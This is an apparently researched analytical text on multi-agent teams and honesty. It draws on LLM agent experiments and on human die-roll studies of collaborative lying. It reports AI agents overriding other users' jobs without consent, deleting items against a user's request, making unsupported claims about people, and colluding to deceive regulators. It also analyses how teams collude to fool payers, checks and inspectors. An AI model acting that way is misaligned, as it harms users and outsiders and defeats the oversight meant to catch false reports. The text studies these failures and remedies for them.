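The coders all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The team's agents had no common goal but drew on the same resource. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 when the team's agents could message each other.

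| Task and measure | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of work done, as a share of the optimum | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release: value of changes included, as a share of the optimum | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

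In a fourth task, a group ordered food or booked a trip, and one member had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

Separate objectives explain only part of these gaps, because the coordinator also had all the requests in one place. In at least 94% of the group orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the message in only 47% to 67% of them. When the researchers reran failed orders without changes, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 45.5% of the time. This rose to 73.1% when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

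Some of the agents' conduct would worry a designer whatever caused the gap. In 65% to 77% of the group orders, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the special request, for example by deleting the item. Agents made unsupported claims about a person in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. A language model identified these claims, and nobody checked its judgements against a human's. Paliskara and colleagues couldn't tell whether the claims lowered the teams' success. An unsupported claim may also be a careless guess rather than an attempt to gain something.

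With the shared computing budget, agents often did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The team usually completed more valuable work in runs where this happened. Overriding one user can raise the total when it is a weighted sum, but these agents had no authority to decide whose work counted for more.

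Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with that authority and no jobs of its own, and told it to create the most value overall. Teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users even beat the coordinator.

The software-release task came closest to testing an instructed team utility. Four agents each wanted their own user's change included, but there wasn't time for all four. On their own, they rarely put the most valuable changes first. The researchers then told the agents the release manager's order of priority. Teams of both models reached 97% of the optimum when a lead also announced which change to drop. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priority order alone, while Sonnet 5 teams without a lead also had to be told which change to drop. These tests used only five runs per scenario,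 but an order of priority, unlike an instruction to cooperate, specifies what agents should do when their users' interests conflict.

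## Honesty toward people outside the team

A priority order that covers only a team's own users leaves out everyone else the team's reports may affect, such as customers, rivals, and whoever measures and pays for its results. The proof that team members gain nothing by lying doesn't apply to lies told to these people, because the members' shared utility function doesn't include these people's utilities.

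### Outsiders with no weight

Suppose a city pays the two rescue robots for each person they free, and their team utility is the payment. The robots have freed one person from a room, but the city knows only that the room held one person or three. It asks each robot for the number, pays for that many people if the answers match, and pays nothing if they differ.

| Payment to the team | B reports "one" | B reports "three" |
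|---|---|---|
| A reports "one" | 1 | 0 |
| A reports "three" | 0 | 3 |

The best joint policy is for both robots to report "three", and this lie is an equilibrium for the same reason that honesty is one inside the team. A robot that told the truth alone would cut its own result from 3 to 0. Both telling the truth is also an equilibrium, but the robots can talk first, and both prefer 3 to the 1 they would get from honesty. They therefore have an incentive to tell each other the true count and then agree to report a false one, as pairs of managers did when reporting to headquarters under Groves payments.

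In a weighted sum, let w₀ be the outsider's weight. If a lie raises the members' part of the sum by g and lowers the outsider's utility by h, the team utility changes by

g − w₀h

An outsider who isn't in the sum has a weight of zero, so the change in the sum is g, however large h is. Since g includes later effects, a team may still be honest with customers who would find out and leave, but it has no such reason to be honest with a customer it will never see again.

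A designer can write a goal like this into a prompt without mentioning deception. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes three language-model agents that run an investment system together. One version of their prompt says they will be "evaluated only based on how much profit the team makes". That instruction gives no weight to regulators or trading partners. Another version instructs the agents to cheat and lie, so any deception under that version could come from obedience rather than the shared goal.

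### Die rolls for individual and shared pay

Economists have studied this kind of lie in people by letting them roll a die in private and paying them for the number they report. The outsider is the experimenter, who pays for the false claims. The experimenter can't catch an individual liar, but can tell from the average report how much a group lied.

*Lying and team incentives* (Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test with 554 people in Bonn and Cologne. Participants reported a die roll, which earned one to five points for those numbers and none for a six, so honest reports would average 2.5 points. Some participants received €1 for each point they reported. Others were paired anonymously, and each received half of the pair's total. In a third group, half of a participant's pay came from their own report and half from a computer's roll, and their report also raised a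 partner's pay. In a fourth, a participant's pay depended partly on a partner's report, but their own report didn't benefit the partner.

| Average report | Own report pays only oneself | Own report also pays the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own pay doesn't depend on another person's report | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Own pay depends partly on another person's report | 3.63 | 3.86 |

Under individual pay, 31% of participants reported a five, compared with 45% under shared pay. If everyone had been honest, the expected share would have been 17%.

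Anyone who cared only about money would have reported a five under every rule. Participants who shared their pay lied more even though an extra point brought them only 50 cents instead of €1, so the size of their own gain can't explain the difference. They may have excused the lie because it helped someone else, or felt less responsible because nobody could tell which partner had lied.

In the table, benefiting a partner raised the average report by 0.05 or 0.23, while sharing responsibility for the total raised it by 0.32 or 0.50. These numbers fit Conrads and colleagues' conclusion that diluted responsibility is the stronger motive. But although the difference of 0.23 could be due to chance, it could also be a real effect. They also ran the mixed groups in a later wave, so some of the differences may come from the participants.

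### Pairs whose reports had to match

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) used a rule much like the city's. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise they earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, one of which determined their pay. Honest pairs would match in 3.33 rounds on average.

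Other pairs had different pay rules for B, and some participants played both roles alone. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of cases in which people lied when the second roll didn't match the first report. If they lied in those cases with probability q and never hid a true match, the expected number of matches is 20 × (1/6 + 5q/6).

| Pay rule | Matches in 20 rounds | Estimated q |
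|---|---|---|
| Both players earn the value of the match | 16.3 | 78% |
| B earns €6 for any match | 15.3 | 72% |
| B earns €1 for any match | 12.2 | 53% |
| B earns €1 whether or not they match | 8.3 | 30% |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 | 46% |

With equal pay, half of the B players reported a match in every round. A players lied too. Their reports averaged 5.02, while honest reports would be expected to average 3.5. Weisel and Shalvi also varied A's pay in the same ways and found almost the same effects on the number of matches, although only B could complete a match. B players therefore seem to have considered what A stood to gain.

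The fourth row is the best evidence that players were willing to lie for a partner. These B players earned nothing by lying, yet they reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have. B's own pay had a larger effect, since reported matches nearly doubled when B shared in the gain.

### Do the results hold up?

Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison with British students and got similar results. Doubling all the payments made no detectable difference. A replication by Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), with the same main title, *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, found that people lied more in pairs than alone, even when the partners sat face to face. Abuova, Tietz and Grueneisen (2025), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, report that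 children aged six to eight in Kazakhstan were more likely to cheat when a partner benefited too.

Shared pay doesn't always lead to lies. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026), 144 people, mostly Hungarian university students, played the role of B with a computer partner they believed was a person. With the ordinary shared reward, the median participant reported three matches in 20 rounds, which is no sign of lying. The stakes were low, and many participants studied biology or psychology, whereas Weisel and Shalvi's were mainly economics students.

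*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis et al., 2021) pooled data from 10,923 participants across 123 experimental conditions. On its scale, 0% means honest reports and 100% means the most profitable lie every time. The average was about 36%, so most groups left a lot of money unclaimed. Scores averaged 47% in laboratories and 13% in field experiments, and the gap was still 27 points after statistical adjustment for other differences. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary teams lie.

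The average calls for caution because Leib and colleagues' 21 tasks range from die rolls to diners who receive too much change. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, criticise another meta-analysis of dishonesty for averaging studies that aren't comparable. Comparisons within one kind of task are more informative.

### Pay, loyalty and diluted guilt

Pay affects how much groups lie, but it doesn't fully explain their lying. In tasks where members reported one after another, Leib and colleagues found that scores rose by 1.3 points for each extra dollar a group could gain. Across all tasks, however, groups with equal pay didn't lie significantly more than groups with unequal pay. This weakens Weisel and Shalvi's suggestion that equal shares are especially corrupting.

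The evidence that loyalty increases lying is mixed. Some people lied for a partner without gaining anything themselves, but Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, found no credible evidence over seven studies that commitment to another person increases lying. They estimated that it multiplies the odds of a dishonest report by 1.08, with a plausible range of 0.97 to 1.20. Personal loyalty is therefore unlikely to have a large effect in tasks like theirs.

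Diluted guilt best explains Conrads and colleagues' results, but Leib and colleagues found no more lying in groups of three than in groups of two, where fewer people share the blame. A partner's example may also make lying feel more acceptable. In repeated games with equal pay, 68% of B players matched A's report every time if A always reported a six, compared with 26% if A didn't. Mokos and colleagues found no significant effect when they programmed A to cheat, though their program only made high reports more likely, which players may not have noticed.

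People also differ in how honest they are toward outsiders. Gross and De Dreu (2020), in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, sorted people by how readily they follow arbitrary rules. On Leib and colleagues' scale, pairs of rule followers scored 16% and pairs of rule breakers 41%. Agents that strictly maximised a shared payment would have scored 100%, so human honesty toward outsiders comes from something other than the team's pay.

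### Giving the outsider a weight

One remedy is to include the outsider's utility in the sum. The lie then stops being worthwhile once

w₀ ≥ g/h

Giving outsiders the same weight as team members may not be enough to make a team honest toward them. Suppose a garage can charge a customer for replacing a part that still works. The money is worth 8 to the mechanics, who are poor, and 5 to the customer. If everyone has a weight of 1, the lie raises the total by 3. The garage has a reason to lie unless the customer's weight is at least 1.6. If the money were worth the same to both sides, equal weights would leave the garage indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

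The garage can care about the customer even though the customer is not on its team. Full reporting is optimal for a team because the listeners use the information to maximise the same function. A customer who learns the truth will keep the money, even if parting with it would raise the total. A designer who wants honesty in every case therefore needs more than a weight for the customer in the utility. The design also needs either a rule against false statements or a penalty for them in the utility.

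The designer also has to know whom a lie would affect and by how much. Asking outsiders gives them a reason to exaggerate their losses, and a team can't ask people it doesn't know about.

People seem to give some weight to outsiders they can identify. Leib and colleagues found that scores were about 17 points lower when lies took money from other participants or a charity instead of the experimenter, but the effect was clear only in tasks where members reported at the same time. Benefiting one outsider can also leave another worse off. When Mokos and colleagues added a small donation to charity for each winning match, lying increased, which cost the experimenter money.

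### Paying only for verified results

A team can't profit from a false report if its pay depends on what actually happened. This requires someone outside the team to observe the result, at least some of the time. If a check occurs with probability p and a proven lie brings a fine of F on top of the lost gain, lying doesn't pay when

pF ≥ (1 − p)g

In Weisel and Shalvi's game, a false pair of sixes earns each player €6, while an honest mismatch earns nothing. If a check only cancelled the €6, lying would still pay on average unless every round were checked, because the liar would have nothing to lose. Adding a fine of €24 per player would remove the average gain from lying if one round in five were checked.

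Checks fail when the team can influence the measurement. Leib and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose engineers worked together to manipulate emissions tests. The regulator looked at the test results, which differed from the pollution on the road. A check also covers only what the inspector measures, so a team can honestly report meeting a sales target while misleading customers about the product's defects.

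If nobody can verify the result, the payer can make less of the pay depend on it. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, when both players earned the value of a match, they together received €8.56 per round, compared with the €1.16 that honest players would have received. When B had a fixed wage, the two together received only €2.80. But a fixed wage gives people no financial reason to work harder, and some B players still lied for A. In the British experiment, adding £2 to everyone's pay in every round may have reduced lying, but the evidence was weak.

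### Rewarding exposure

The payer can also try to get one member to report the lie. In *Scientific American*, Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing. The meta-analysis excluded tasks that punished lying, so it provides no evidence on how well this works.

For example, a pair might gain 12 from a lie, 6 for each member. If one member exposes the lie, both lose the gain, the other pays a fine of 12, and the whistleblower receives a reward of 8. A self-interested member does better to expose the lie, since 8 is more than 6. The pair can't profit by staging a lie and exposing it, because together they would lose 4.

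The same reward has no effect on members who maximise the pair's total, since they compare a gain of 12 from silence with a loss of 4 from exposure. The reward would have to exceed 24 to persuade them to expose a lie. But a pair that lied and then collected a reward of 25 would have 13 left after the fine, more than it would get from honesty. For any fine, a reward large enough to make a fully united team expose its lies also makes it profitable for the team to lie and then collect the reward.

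Rewards for exposing a partner therefore work only if members have some interests of their own. Even then, the pair can agree to stay silent. The partner would lose 18 if exposed, so they could offer part of that to a whistleblower who would gain only 2 by speaking up. Such a deal is hard to enforce, but the managers who colluded against headquarters nearly always kept their agreements without enforcement.

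An outside inspector who is rewarded for exposing lies doesn't share the team's gain, but must support each accusation with evidence that a third party can check. Otherwise, false accusations would earn the reward too. The team may also bribe the inspector. With the same gain and total fine, the team would pay up to 24 to avoid exposure, so an inspector who receives 8 for each exposed lie could earn more by taking a bribe to keep quiet.
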